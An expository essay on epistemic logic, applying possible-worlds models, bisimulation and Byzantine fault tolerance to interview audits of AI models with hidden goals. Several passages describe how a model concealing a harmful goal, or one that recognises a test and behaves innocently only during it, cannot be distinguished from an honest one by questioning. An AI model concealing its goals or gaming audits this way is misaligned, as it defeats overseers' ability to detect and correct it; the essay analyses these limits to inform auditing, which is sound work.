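# Limits on what questioning can reveal about another agent's internal states

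## What does it take for questions to reveal an internal state?

Asking is one of the main ways to find out what another agent wants, believes or remembers. The questioner never observes these internal states directly and has only a transcript, which is the record of questions and answers together with any other observable behaviour. Logicians, computer scientists, economists and philosophers have all studied how much a transcript can establish about the respondent, the agent being questioned. The same problem arises in interview audits, which assess an AI model's goals or tendencies through conversation with it. Researchers test this method on models in which they have planted a hidden goal.

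Suppose an auditor asks a model, "Is your goal A?" The auditor has already narrowed the goal down to A, which is harmless, or B, which is not. The auditor also knows that the model either answers honestly or always says its goal is A, so there are four possible combinations of goal and way of answering.

| Possibility | Goal | Way of answering | Reply to "Is your goal A?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | A | honest | yes |
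| Honest B | B | honest | no |
| Scripted A | A | always says "A" | yes |
| Scripted B | B | always says "A" | yes |

If the model replies "no", only honest B fits, so the auditor knows that the goal is B. If it replies "yes", honest B is ruled out, but three possibilities remain. In one of them, scripted B, the goal is still the harmful one, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the goal is good.

Rewording or repeating the question does not help. "Is your goal B?" divides the four possibilities in the same way, with "yes" and "no" swapped, and asking again brings the same reply. A question on another subject helps only if scripted B would answer it differently from honest A. If a scripted model answers every question just as honest A would, the auditor cannot tell the two apart by asking questions.

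### Possible worlds and announcements

The table is a small possible-worlds model, also called a Kripke model. Such a model consists of a set of possible situations ("worlds"), the facts that hold in each, and, for each agent, a relation linking the worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka based the logic of knowledge on possible worlds in 1962. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of a woman named Zoe who can hear a yard but cannot see it. The yard may or may not contain a hen, and may or may not contain a dog, which gives four worlds. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks, so Zoe can tell the worlds with a hen from those without one, but she cannot tell apart two worlds that differ only in whether there is a dog. If there is a hen, she therefore knows it, but she does not know whether there is a dog.

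The general definition is that an agent knows a claim if the claim is true in every situation the agent cannot rule out. In symbols, with *K*ₐφ for "agent *a* knows φ" and *R*ₐ for the relation linking the worlds that *a* cannot tell apart:

*K*ₐφ is true in world *w* if and only if φ is true in every world *w*′ such that *w* *R*ₐ *w*′.

Before the first question, the auditor's relation links all four possibilities, so the auditor does not know the model's goal. If the model knows its goal and its way of answering, its own relation links each possibility only to itself.

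Someone who cannot rule out a possibility may never have considered it, so "cannot rule out" does not mean "thinks might be true". Holliday (2018), in *Epistemic Logic and Epistemology*, gives the example of a spymaster who has trusted one spy for years. It may never cross the spymaster's mind that this spy has defected, but it does not follow that he knows the spy is loyal. Similarly, an auditor who has never thought of scripted B has not thereby ruled it out.

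The person who writes down the model can make a similar mistake, because standard epistemic logic fixes the facts of interest at the outset. If that person leaves the two scripted rows out of the table, a "yes" would prove that the goal is A. Any proof by questioning holds only relative to a list of possibilities, which the auditor has to justify on other grounds.

Dynamic epistemic logic studies how knowledge changes when agents receive information. Its simplest event is the public announcement, which Jan Plaza formalised in 1989. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016), announcing a claim deletes every possible world in which the claim is false and leaves the facts and links among the remaining worlds unchanged. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* gives an example in which Ann and Bob each hold a red or white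 card and see only their own. Ann truthfully tells Bob that hers is red, which removes the two worlds in which she holds a white card. Because Bob can see his own card, only one world remains possible for him and he now knows both cards, while Ann still does not know Bob's.

The rule assumes that announcements are true and that everybody accepts them. An auditor cannot assume this, so it matters what the model has announced by saying "yes". If the auditor takes the announcement to be "my goal is A", the auditor deletes both possibilities with goal B, including the actual situation if that is scripted B. (In a rival logic by Gerbrandy and Groeneveld, also covered in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agents accept what they hear and may end up treating the actual situation as impossible.) The safer reading is only that the model *answered* "yes". The auditor knows this for certain, and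 it deletes only honest B.

Public observation logic turns the weaker reading into a general method. Ghosh, Ghosh and Schwarzentruber (2025), in *Reasoning About Knowledge on Regular Expressions is 2EXPTIME-complete*, assign each world the sequences of observations expected there. A world remains possible as long as the observations so far could be the beginning of one of its expected sequences. They give the example of a drone near a border that has to work out which territory it is over from the trees below. It should see spruce, pine, cedar and fir on one side, and spruce, pine, larch and fir on the other. Any number of spruces followed by any number of pines fits both territories, so the drone stays uncertain at that point, but a cedar would show that it is over the first.

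The method carries over to an audit if we specify which replies to expect from each possible combination of goal and way of answering. Those expectations also depend on the protocol, which sets who may ask what, in which order, and what the questioner gets to see. *On verifying expectations and observations of intelligent agents* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) likewise ties an agent's expectations to the protocols in force. The drone can wait to see a cedar, but the auditor may have no comparable observation to wait for, because scripted B's replies will never differ from honest A's if the script is complete.

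### When questioning can settle a claim

Two possibilities are indistinguishable if they give the same transcripts, or the same probabilities of transcripts, under every line of questioning the protocol allows. This is a stronger condition than that the auditor cannot tell them apart yet. For example, the auditor cannot tell honest A from honest B before the interview, but they are distinguishable because one question separates them. Honest A is indistinguishable from a completely scripted B, since no question the protocol allows would separate them.

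Questioning can settle a claim only if no two indistinguishable possibilities differ on it. Suppose a claim is true in one possibility and false in another that is indistinguishable from it. The second could produce any transcript that the first could. So if the first is actual, no answer rules out the second, and the questioner never comes to know that the claim is true.

"Settle" here means settle whichever possibility is actual, and a questioner may get lucky without that guarantee. The auditor who faces honest B learns the goal from one reply. The claim "the goal is A" still fails the criterion, because honest A and scripted B are indistinguishable and differ on it. The claim "the model is honest and its goal is B" passes, since "no" proves it and "yes" disproves it. (Logicians have a related tool, bisimulation, a step-by-step matching of two models which guarantees that no formula of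 the logic separates the matched situations.)

Evidence verifies a claim if it rules out every possibility in which the claim is false, and refutes it if it rules out every possibility in which the claim is true. The reply "no" refutes "the goal is A", but the reply "yes" neither verifies nor refutes it. Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, distinguish evidence that verifies a claim from a claim that is *verifiable*. A claim is verifiable only if some method never errs and leads to belief in the claim whenever it is true. A claim is refutable if its negation is verifiable, and decidable if it is both verifiable and refutable. "The goal is B" is not verifiable, even though a "no" would verify it, because scripted B never says "no". An auditor who has caught several models with goal B therefore cannot infer that the same questions would catch every such model.

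Passing the criterion does not guarantee an answer in finite time. Genin and Kelly consider someone watching an unknown program run. The observer will eventually see the program halt if it does, but no finite stretch of watching can prove that it will run forever. Universal generalisations work the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes an ornithologist examining ravens one after another. A single white raven refutes "all ravens are black", but no finite number of black ones verifies it. If there is no limit to the questions one could ask, the claim "this model never gives a harmful answer" can likewise be refuted by one harmful reply but never proved by any finite number of harmless ones.

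The ornithologist is nevertheless much better off than the auditor of a completely scripted model. Somebody who believes that all ravens are black until a counterexample turns up will end with the right belief about the observed ravens, without ever being certain of having reached it. This works because the two hypotheses predict different observations at some point, which they would not if the only white raven were never seen. The replies of honest A and scripted B never differ, so an auditor who believes "A" until a reply contradicts it will believe it forever in both cases. The ornithologist cannot become certain after any finite number of observations, but the auditor could not tell A from B even after seeing all the behaviour the protocol allows.

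All of this concerns certainty, and an auditor may be content with a high probability. Let *p* be the probability, before the interview, that the goal is A, and let *c* be the probability that a model with goal B is scripted. Models with goal A always reply "yes", and models with goal B do so only if they are scripted, so by Bayes' rule

P(goal is A | "yes") = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*).

If *p* and *c* are both one half, a "yes" raises the probability of A from 50% to about 67%. If *c* is instead one in a hundred, the probability rises to 99%. The reply is evidence in both cases, but its strength depends almost entirely on *c*, an estimate of how common concealment is among models with goal B. This interview cannot improve that estimate, and a second "yes" would not change the probability of A.

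Repetition helps against an imperfect script. Suppose a concealing model with goal B slips and says "no" one time in ten, independently each time. The chance that it says "yes" *n* times in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 1% at 44 questions and never reaches zero. For such cases, Genin and Kelly call a claim verifiable "in chance" if, for any limit on the probability of error, some method stays within the limit and, when the claim is true, becomes ever more likely to accept it as the data grow. Even by this weaker standard, tosses can refute but not verify the hypothesis that a coin is exactly fair, since a coin with a slight enough bias looks almost the same. Nor can the auditor detect a perfect script by this standard, because honest A and scripted B produce every transcript with the same probability, so any test passes both equally often.

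An interview may fail to reveal an internal state for several reasons. The respondent may not know its own state. In the logic of *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (Van Ditmarsch, 2011), an agent tells the truth when it believes its claim and lies when it believes the opposite, so a model with goal B that sincerely believes its goal is A can answer "yes" when asked whether its goal is A without lying. The respondent may also know the answer and lie, perhaps because it has an incentive to answer as an innocent respondent would, as when the auditor approves only models with goal A. The questioner may stop before asking the question that would separate the remaining possibilities. The respondent may recognise the test and behave like honest A only while the test lasts. Finally, some facts may make no difference to behaviour under any circumstances, so observing the respondent for longer would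 not rule out any of the rival possibilities.

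## What stays hidden when every answer is truthful?

Suppose the respondent says only what it knows to be true, and the questioner knows this. In the example of the harmless goal A and the harmful goal B, this rules out the two scripted possibilities, and a respondent that knows its own goal reveals it in one reply. Logicians can say fairly precisely what can still stay hidden.

An honest speaker cannot state a truth it does not know. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, a handbook chapter by van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), illustrates this with a card puzzle. Alice and Betty each draw three cards from a pack of seven, and Eve gets the last one. Alice and Betty want to learn each other's hands through announcements that Eve also hears, without Eve finding out who holds any card but her own. If Alice named Eve's card, Betty would know that Alice holds the remaining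 three. But Alice does not know Eve's card, so she cannot honestly name it.

The puzzle nevertheless has a solution. Suppose the cards are numbered 0 to 6, and Alice holds 0, 1 and 2, Betty holds 3, 4 and 5, and Eve holds 6. Alice announces that her hand is one of 012, 034, 056, 135 and 246. Betty crosses out every hand that contains one of her own cards, which leaves 012. Eve can cross out only 056 and 246. Each of the cards 0 to 5 appears in at least one of the three remaining hands but not in all of them, so Eve cannot tell who holds any of them. Betty then announces that Eve holds 6, so Alice can work out Betty's hand, but Eve learns nothing new.

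Eve hears all these announcements, and they are all true. Truthfulness is therefore not enough for the questioner if the respondent can choose which truths to tell. From here on, we assume that the respondent also answers every question as fully as it can.

### Pooling what both parties know

Distributed knowledge is what a group would know if its members combined their information. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Alice knows that if her child is at the playground, Betty's is too, and Betty knows the converse. Neither knows that the children are together (both there or both elsewhere), but they could work it out by talking. Write *R*₁ for the questioner's relation between worlds it cannot tell apart, *R*₂ for the respondent's, and *D*φ for "φ is distributed knowledge between them". Then

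*D*φ is true in world *w* if and only if φ is true in every world *w*′ such that both *w* *R*₁ *w*′ and *w* *R*₂ *w*′.

In other words, the pair can rule out a world if either of them can.

Honest conversation cannot tell the questioner more than the two parties' combined information already implies. Suppose that in world *w* neither party can rule out *w*′. The respondent then has the same information in both worlds, so if its replies depend only on its information, it gives the same replies in both. The questioner would also ask the same questions. Neither party can therefore tell *w* from *w*′ after the exchange, or after any later exchange. If neither party has information about some internal state of the respondent, conversation will not reveal it.

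This argument applies only to replies that depend on what the respondent knows. A doctor may learn something from a patient's reflexes that the patient does not know, and a transcript that records such behaviour can contain information that is not distributed knowledge.

Even "I don't know" can help to pool information. *The Logic of Data Access and Data Exchanges* (Baltag and Smets, 2026) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each receive a whole number, 0 or higher. Each sees only their own, and both know that the numbers are consecutive. Alice has 2 and Bob has 3. When asked whether they know each other's number, both say "I don't know". Neither can have 0, since the holder of 0 would have known that the other had 1. When both say "I don't know" again, neither can have 1. The third time, Alice says she knows Bob's number, while Bob still does not know hers, and any listener can then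 work out that she has 2 and he has 3.

Repeating a question to the scripted model was useless because its reply never changed. Here Alice and Bob are asked what they know, and each round of answers changes that. With the numbers 100 and 101, both would have to say "I don't know" a hundred times before either could answer.

Alice could have saved time by looking at Bob's number. Baltag and Smets also model an agent that gains access to another's entire database. Afterwards, the agent knows exactly what was distributed knowledge between the two. *Logic of (Common or Distributed)\* Knowledge* (Shi, 2025) extends such "reading events" to cases where an agent reads what a whole group knows in common.

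### When the shared language has no words for the difference

Conversation does not always reveal as much as reading agents' internal states directly. In *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed*, van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer argue that a useful notion of group knowledge should satisfy a "principle of full communication". Under this principle, whatever the group knows follows logically from sentences that individual members know, so the members could establish it by telling each other those sentences. They show that distributed knowledge, as standardly defined, can violate the principle.

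Roelofsen (2005), in *Exploring Logical Perspectives on Distributed Information and its Dynamics*, gives a counterexample with four worlds, which we can picture as the possible outcomes of two coin tosses. The questioner and the respondent each toss a coin and see only their own. They can say "the coins match", combine sentences with "not" and "and", and talk about what either of them knows, but they have no words for heads or tails.

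| World (questioner's coin, respondent's coin) | Do the coins match? | Worlds the questioner cannot rule out | Worlds the respondent cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | yes | HH, HT | HH, TH |
| HT | no | HH, HT | HT, TT |
| TH | no | TH, TT | HH, TH |
| TT | yes | TH, TT | HT, TT |

Suppose both coins show heads. HH is the only world that neither party can rule out, so it is distributed knowledge that the coins match. Yet neither party knows that they match, and nothing the respondent can honestly say will help. Whichever of the four worlds is actual, each party leaves open one world in which the coins match and one in which they don't. "I don't know whether they match" and "I know that you don't know" are therefore true in all four worlds. Every other sentence the respondent knows is also true in all four, so announcing it rules nothing out.

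A word for "heads" would solve the problem. A third coin, visible to both, on the table would also solve it if the respondent could say "my coin matches the one on the table". The respondent could also show its coin.

Logicians differ on whether such a group should count as knowing that the coins match. Galimullin and Kuijer (2025) explain in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* that, under the standard definition, the members only need to have the information between them. The members might share it by pointing at the worlds they consider impossible, or by merging their databases or neural networks. Under the stricter definition, only information they can put into sentences counts.

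The same could happen in an interview audit. If an honest model drew an internal distinction that the interview had no words for, it could, like the respondent, answer every question truthfully without revealing the distinction. An auditor might then have to look inside the model to find it.

Full communication holds in finite models where, for any two worlds, some sentence is true in one and false in the other. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that in such a model, every set of worlds has a sentence that is true in exactly those worlds. The respondent can therefore share all its information about the situation in one announcement, by stating the sentence that is true in exactly the worlds it cannot rule out. The questioner is then left with only the worlds that neither party could rule out. Full communication fails in some infinite models, even though every two worlds in them also differ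 on some sentence.

Roelofsen found that the principle holds in a model if and only if, for every world and every group, any sentence consistent with everything the members individually know is true in some world that none of them can rule out. (These are sentences of basic epistemic logic, which has no operator for distributed knowledge.) The coins violate this condition in HH, because "The coins do not match" is consistent with everything the two parties know but false in the only world that neither can rule out. Roelofsen later published the result in a journal article, *Distributed knowledge* (2007).

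### Why further questions do not help

To prove that no sentence helps with the coins, we need bisimulation, the step-by-step matching of models mentioned earlier. A bisimulation between two models is a non-empty relation *Z* between their worlds that meets three conditions whenever *w* *Z* *v*:

- The same basic facts hold in *w* and *v*.
- For every agent *a* and every world *w*′ with *w* *R*ₐ *w*′, there is a world *v*′ with *v* *R*ₐ *v*′ and *w*′ *Z* *v*′.
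- For every agent *a* and every world *v*′ with *v* *R*ₐ *v*′, there is a world *w*′ with *w* *R*ₐ *w*′ and *w*′ *Z* *v*′.

Two worlds, which may belong to the same model, are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs them. In the coin example, we can pair HH with TT, and HT with TH. The only basic fact, whether the coins match, is the same within each pair. In HH the questioner also considers HT possible, and in TT it also considers TH possible, which is paired with HT. The other cases work the same way.

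The same sentences are true in bisimilar worlds, as long as the sentences contain only basic facts, "not", "and", and operators for individual and common knowledge. (A group has common knowledge of something if all its members know it, all know that all know it, and so on.) Van Ditmarsch and colleagues state this theorem for all possible-worlds models. The proof starts with basic facts and works up to longer sentences. Suppose *w* and *v* are bisimilar and *K*ₐφ is true in *w*. Take any world *v*′ that *a* cannot rule out in *v*. By the third condition, *v*′ is bisimilar to some world *w*′ that *a* cannot rule out in *w*. Since φ is true in *w*′, it is also true in *v*′ by the previous step of the proof. This holds for every such *v*′, so *K*ₐφ is true in *v*.

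The theorem does not cover distributed knowledge. The coin model is bisimilar to a model with two worlds, "match" and "no match", in which neither party can tell the worlds apart. The parties know the same sentences in both models, but in the two-world model they have no further information to pool. Some logicians therefore merge bisimilar worlds before asking what a group knows.

Bisimilar worlds that survive a truthful public announcement remain bisimilar. Two bisimilar worlds agree on whether φ is true, so announcing φ deletes both or neither, and the surviving pairs still satisfy all three conditions for bisimulation.

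The result extends to answers that only some people hear. *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions* (Baltag, Moss and Solecki) develops a logic for announcements to some agents while others look on or suspect something. It uses action models, which list the possible actions, the condition under which each can occur, and which actions each agent cannot tell apart. *Endogenizing Epistemic Actions* (Nalls and Bjorndahl, 2017) gives the example of Carl, who tells Bob whether a company policy has passed while Anne watches from too far away to hear. Carl can tell Bob "it passed" only if the policy passed, and "it failed" only if it failed. Bob can tell these two actions apart, but Anne cannot.

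The worlds after the update are pairs (*w*, σ), where σ is an action whose condition holds in *w*. The basic facts in (*w*, σ) are the same as in *w*. An agent can tell (*w*, σ) from (*w*′, σ′) exactly when it can tell *w* from *w*′ or σ from σ′. A public announcement is the special case with only one action.

Suppose that *Z* matches *w* with *v*, and that the conditions on actions are sentences covered by the theorem. If an action σ can occur in *w*, its condition also holds in *v*, so we can match (*w*, σ) with (*v*, σ). The basic facts agree because the update does not change them. If an agent cannot tell (*w*, σ) from (*w*′, σ′), then it cannot tell *w* from *w*′, so *Z* matches *w*′ with some *v*′ that the agent cannot tell from *v*. The condition for σ′ holds in *w*′ and therefore in *v*′, so (*v*′, σ′) exists, and the agent cannot tell it from (*v*, σ). The third condition follows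 in the same way with the models swapped.

*Logics for Epistemic Actions* (2022) proves that a language with operators for private announcements is more expressive than one with operators for public announcements. By the argument above, though, even private announcements cannot distinguish bisimilar worlds.

This limits what any series of questions can reveal. Suppose the questioner cannot tell two worlds apart, and every world the respondent leaves open in either one is bisimilar to one it leaves open in the other. The respondent then knows the same sentences in both worlds and can honestly give the same answers. Announcements preserve this matching, so the same holds after every exchange. HH and HT are such a pair, since in both the respondent leaves open one world where the coins match and one where they don't.

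The limit holds only for a fixed language. Adding a single word, such as "heads", can break the matching, and so can showing the coin. To cover reading as well as talking, Roelofsen defines a stricter "collective" bisimulation, which must also match the worlds that each group's combined information leaves open. No world in the two-world model is collectively bisimilar to HH. *Communication Pattern Logic* (2022) proves that collective bisimulation still holds after updates in which agents share information according to a pattern of who hears from whom.

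Questions can also fail when two situations are not bisimilar. HH and HT are not bisimilar, because the coins match in only one of them, but the respondent still cannot help the questioner tell them apart. Even when a sentence that distinguishes two situations exists, it may be long. For every number *n*, van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe two models that agree on all sentences with fewer than *n* nested uses of "knows" but differ on a more deeply nested one.

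### Truths that an announcement destroys

An announcement can also make itself false. If someone truthfully tells you "the meeting is cancelled, and you do not know that it is", you now know it is cancelled, so the sentence is no longer true. Logicians call a sentence of the form "*p*, and you do not know that *p*" a Moore sentence, after the philosopher G. E. Moore.

You can never know a Moore sentence of the form "*p*, and you do not know *p*" while it is true. If you knew the whole sentence, you would know *p*. You would also know that you do not know *p*, and since only truths can be known, you would not know *p*, which is a contradiction. But Galimullin and Kuijer point out that a Moore sentence can be distributed knowledge. Another person may know *p* while you know that you do not. If the two of you talk, you both learn that the sentence *was* true. Under the standard definition, distributed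 knowledge concerns the situation before the members shared their information.

In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published an argument, now called Fitch's paradox of knowability, that poses a problem for the view that every truth can be known. Suppose that every truth can be known, and that some truth *p* is not known. Then "*p*, and nobody knows that *p*" is also a truth, so it can be known. But nobody can know it, because anyone who did would know *p*, which would make the second half false. It follows that if all truths can be known, all truths are already known. Most philosophers find this conclusion absurd.

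Balbiani, Baltag and colleagues (2008), in *'Knowable' as 'Known After an Announcement'*, gave "can be known" a precise meaning. They added an operator to the logic of public announcements that means "some truthful announcement would make this sentence true". A sentence is then knowable if, whenever it is true, some truthful announcement would let the agent know it. Moore sentences fail this test, but any sentence that ascribes no ignorance to anyone passes, because it stays true when someone announces it. Announcements only remove possibilities, so they cannot take away knowledge that somebody already has.

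In *Everything is Knowable* (2012), van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Iliev replied that every sentence is knowable in a weaker sense. For every φ, some truthful announcement would leave the agent knowing *whether* φ is true. Their result concerns models in which each agent's relation divides the worlds into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart, as in the coin example. Suppose someone truthfully announces, for each basic fact mentioned in φ, whether it obtains. All remaining worlds then agree on these facts, so they are bisimilar as far as φ is concerned. This means that φ has the same truth value in all of them, and the agent knows what it is.

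For the Moore sentence "*p*, and you do not know that *p*", it is enough to announce *p*. You then know *p*, so you also know that the sentence is now false. But as van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Iliev acknowledge, such an announcement tells you whether a sentence φ is true afterwards and may not tell you whether it was true before. Suppose a questioner wants to find out whether the respondent knows a password. If someone says the password aloud, the questioner can be sure that the respondent knows it now, but does not learn whether the respondent knew it earlier. An honest respondent would have revealed that if the questioner had asked "What is the password?" instead.

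The theorem also allows the announcer to state any truth, whereas an honest respondent can state only what it knows. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that interviewing such a respondent would settle φ.

Ignorance is harder to establish than knowledge. According to *Positive Announcements* (2018), a message that an agent demonstrably received can show that it knows a basic fact, and this knowledge is stable, but to verify that an agent does *not* know something, we have to assume that nobody has told it secretly. An honest "I don't know" avoids this difficulty, but it may be out of date by the next question.

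### Questions as divisions of possibilities

So far, questions have mattered only through their answers. *Toward a Dynamic Logic of Questions* (van Benthem and Minică, 2012) treats asking a question and resolving it as separate events. It adds to a possible-worlds model a second relation, which links worlds that the current question treats alike. Asking whether *p* cuts the links between worlds where *p* is true and worlds where it is false, without changing what anyone knows. Resolving the question then lets the agents tell these two groups of worlds apart.

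Some questions don't divide the worlds into separate groups. If Eve asks Alice to name one of her cards, Alice can truthfully say "0", "1" or "2", and the sets of worlds that fit these answers overlap. Inquisitive epistemic logic can handle such questions because it identifies a question with all the bodies of information that would settle it. In the version presented in *On the expressive power of inquisitive epistemic logic* (Ciardelli and Otto, 2023), a set of worlds settles whether *p* if *p* is true in all of them or false in all of them. An agent knows whether *p* if the set of worlds it cannot rule out settles the question. The logic can also express that an agent wants to find out whether *p*.

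This richer language still cannot distinguish bisimilar situations, though bisimulation here must match the questions agents are interested in as well as what they know. Ciardelli and Otto prove that, over certain natural classes of models, inquisitive epistemic logic expresses exactly the properties that are definable in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") and never differ between bisimilar situations.

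The replies to a question may divide the worlds differently from the question itself, and the questioner has only the replies to go on. An honest respondent, asked whether *p*, says "yes" if it knows *p*, "no" if it knows that *p* is false, and "I don't know" otherwise. The replies therefore sort the worlds by what the respondent knows about *p*, which matches sorting them by *p* itself only if the respondent always knows whether *p* is true. In the opening example, "Is your goal A?" divides the four worlds by goal, but the respondent gives the same reply in scripted B as in the two worlds where its goal is A.

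## What can be learned from someone who may lie?

A questioner who cannot count on truthful answers needs some other assumption about how the respondent answers. Without one, questioning establishes nothing about the respondent's goal, because a respondent with any goal could give any set of answers. Computer scientists have studied this case since the early 1980s, because a computer network has to keep working when some of its computers break down or an attacker takes control of them. Mathematicians and logicians have studied liars who can lie only so often or only according to a known rule.

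### Agents that may send any message

Computer scientists call an agent Byzantine if it may depart from its instructions in any way. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan even though some may be traitors. A Byzantine agent can send any message, regardless of its internal state, and can tell different agents different things. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues, 2019) treats malicious and broken agents in the same way, so the reason for an agent's behavior is irrelevant here.

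In their model, even an agent's own records can be wrong. A faulty agent may record a message that nobody sent, or remember doing something it never did. Every real event has a fake counterpart that leaves exactly the same record, so the agent cannot tell the two apart. We will call an agent "sound" if it has had no fault so far. (The literature says "correct".)

Most results assume a limit, *f*, on the number of faulty agents. Fruzsa (2024) explains in *Agents' Knowledge and Its Limits in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* that any agent may be faulty, but at most *f* are faulty in a single run, meaning one complete history of the system.

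Suppose that *f* is at least 1 and that the questioner is one of the agents. Kuznets, Prosperi, Schmid and Fruzsa showed that the questioner can then never know that any event on its record really happened. Their argument follows the philosophical thought experiment of a brain in a vat, which receives made-up signals and takes them for the outside world:

1. Take any run and any moment in it, and look at everything the questioner has recorded up to then.
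2. Construct a second run with the same starting point. In this run, replace every event the questioner recorded with its fake counterpart, and every action it recorded with a false memory of that action.
3. Let all the other agents do nothing in the second run.

The questioner's records are the same in both runs. The second run is possible because only one agent in it, the questioner, is faulty. None of the recorded events happened in the second run, so the questioner cannot know that they happened in the first. The questioner also cannot know that it is sound, because it is faulty in the second run.

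The argument holds even if nothing ever goes wrong in the first run, because it only requires that a fault be possible. It also assumes that the questioner can suffer any kind of fault and that the other agents can stay inactive for any length of time. The original result was about systems without a shared clock. Schlögl, Schmid and Kuznets extended it to agents with perfect clocks in *The Persistence of False Memory* (2020).

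### Can one agent know that another is faulty?

The respondent has done nothing wrong in the second run, so the questioner cannot know that the respondent is faulty, however outrageous the recorded messages are.

Whether the questioner can know that the respondent is *sound* depends on *f*. If *f* is at least 2, the questioner can never know this. We can add to the second run a fault that affects the respondent and leaves no trace in the questioner's records, so the questioner cannot rule out the resulting run either.

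There is an exception when *f* is 1, meaning that at most one agent can be faulty. An agent can sometimes discover its own fault by comparing its recorded actions with its instructions. If it remembers an action that its instructions did not allow, either it performed the action or the memory is false, and both are faults. It can then conclude that all the other agents are sound. *A New Hope* (van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and Kuznets, 2022) uses different axioms for this case, because ruling out knowledge that others are sound would also rule out self-diagnosis.

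*Knowledge-based analysis of the Firing Rebels problem* (Fruzsa, 2021) lists limits on plain knowledge that depend on how many agents can become faulty. If at least one agent can become faulty, no agent can know that an event really happened, that the agent itself is sound, or that another agent is faulty. If more than one can become faulty, no agent can know that another is sound either.

Other papers seem to disagree. Schlögl and Schmid (2023), in *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, give a procedure by which one agent can detect that others are faulty. But the procedure yields what they call belief, which is knowledge on the condition that the agent itself is sound. With *B*ₐφ for "agent *a* believes φ",

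*B*ₐφ = *K*ₐ(*a* is sound → φ).

This condition excludes the brain in a vat. Suppose the questioner receives a message that the respondent's instructions never allow, such as an account of its past that contradicts an earlier one. If the questioner is sound, the message really arrived, so the respondent must have broken its instructions. The questioner therefore believes, but does not know, that the respondent is faulty. According to Schlögl and Schmid, the message must be one that no sound respondent would send in *any* run. A message that is merely false this time does not qualify, because a sound respondent might have sent it in other circumstances.

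*A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2024) distinguishes knowledge from belief. Agents can sometimes *know* that they are faulty themselves, and sometimes *believe* that others are. The table lists the possibilities when at least one agent can become faulty. The last entry on belief follows from the definition and the limit *f*.

| Claim | Can an agent know it? | Can an agent believe it, in this sense? |
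|---|---|---|
| "This event really happened" | never | yes, if it observed the event or has enough reports |
| "I am sound" | never | always, since the belief is conditional on it |
| "I am faulty" | sometimes, from its own records | only if it knows it |
| "That agent is faulty" | never | sometimes, after an impossible message |
| "That agent is sound" | only if *f* = 1 and it discovers its own fault | yes, if it can place all *f* possible faults among the others |

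Belief is the more useful notion for an audit because auditors normally assume their own logs are accurate. It also makes that assumption explicit. If someone has tampered with the log, a conclusion that follows from it can still be false.

### What a message from a possible liar tells the recipient

Suppose the respondent's instructions are to say φ only if it believes φ. If the questioner hears "φ", it cannot infer that φ is true, or even that the respondent believes it. As *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (2023) explains, it can infer only that *if* the respondent is sound, *then* the respondent believes φ. Logicians call this conditional "hope" and write it as

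*H*_bφ = (*b* is sound → *B*_bφ).

"Hope" here has little to do with the ordinary sense of the word. If *b* is faulty, *H*_bφ is true for every φ, because the condition that *b* is sound fails. If *b* is sound, then *b* knows that φ is true provided that *b* is sound. Only truths can be known, so φ is true. A sound questioner who receives the message "φ" therefore learns that either the respondent is faulty or φ is true. Likewise, the auditor in the opening example learned from the reply "yes" only that the model was scripted or had goal A.

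*A New Hope*, by van Ditmarsch and colleagues, defines an agent as faulty if it hopes for a contradiction, in which case it hopes for everything. The paper also proves that no sentence built from ordinary facts and "knows" can express that an agent is sound. The proof uses bisimulation to show that two worlds can match in all those facts and in what everybody knows, yet differ in whether an agent is sound. A language for questioning possible liars therefore also needs either a word for "sound" or an operator like hope.

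An agent also cannot always act on its hopes as it can on its beliefs. It always knows what it believes, but it may not know what it hopes, because it does not know whether it is faulty.

Schlögl and Schmid's procedure accepts one kind of message from a single source without further checks: "I am faulty". A sound agent would never send this message, so it is true whenever an agent sends it. This does not work for other confessions, because a faulty respondent could say "my goal is B" when its goal is A.

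### Why *f* + 1 matching reports are enough

Hope explains how a questioner can learn from several senders, some of whom may lie. Suppose at most *f* senders are faulty and *f* + 1 different senders report φ. Then at least one of the senders who reported φ, call it *b*, must be sound. The report from *b* gives the questioner *H*_bφ, and since *b* is sound, φ is true. The questioner does not need to find out which sender is *b*.

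If up to *f* agents may be faulty, *f* reports could all come from faulty senders. Kuznets and colleagues call it a folklore result that agents who communicate directly need at least *f* + 1 confirmations. *Communication Modalities* (2024) points out that the ordinary logic of knowledge has trouble explaining this rule. A single message from a possible liar does not seem to increase the recipient's knowledge, but enough such messages together do, and the logic has no means of counting them.

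The rule requires the questioner itself to be sound, so the questioner gains belief rather than knowledge. In Schlögl and Schmid's version, φ must also be a claim that stays true once it is true, such as "the alarm has gone off", because a message may arrive long after the sender wrote it.

The reports must also reach the questioner by separate routes. If three witnesses send their accounts through the same courier, a dishonest courier could forge all three. Schlögl and Schmid therefore count only chains of messages that share no agent.

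Each liar the questioner catches reduces the number of reports it needs. If the questioner believes that *k* particular agents are faulty, it needs only *f* − *k* + 1 reports that do not pass through any of them. For example, if *f* is 3 and the questioner has caught two liars, two such reports are enough. Once it has caught all three, it can believe a single report from anyone else.

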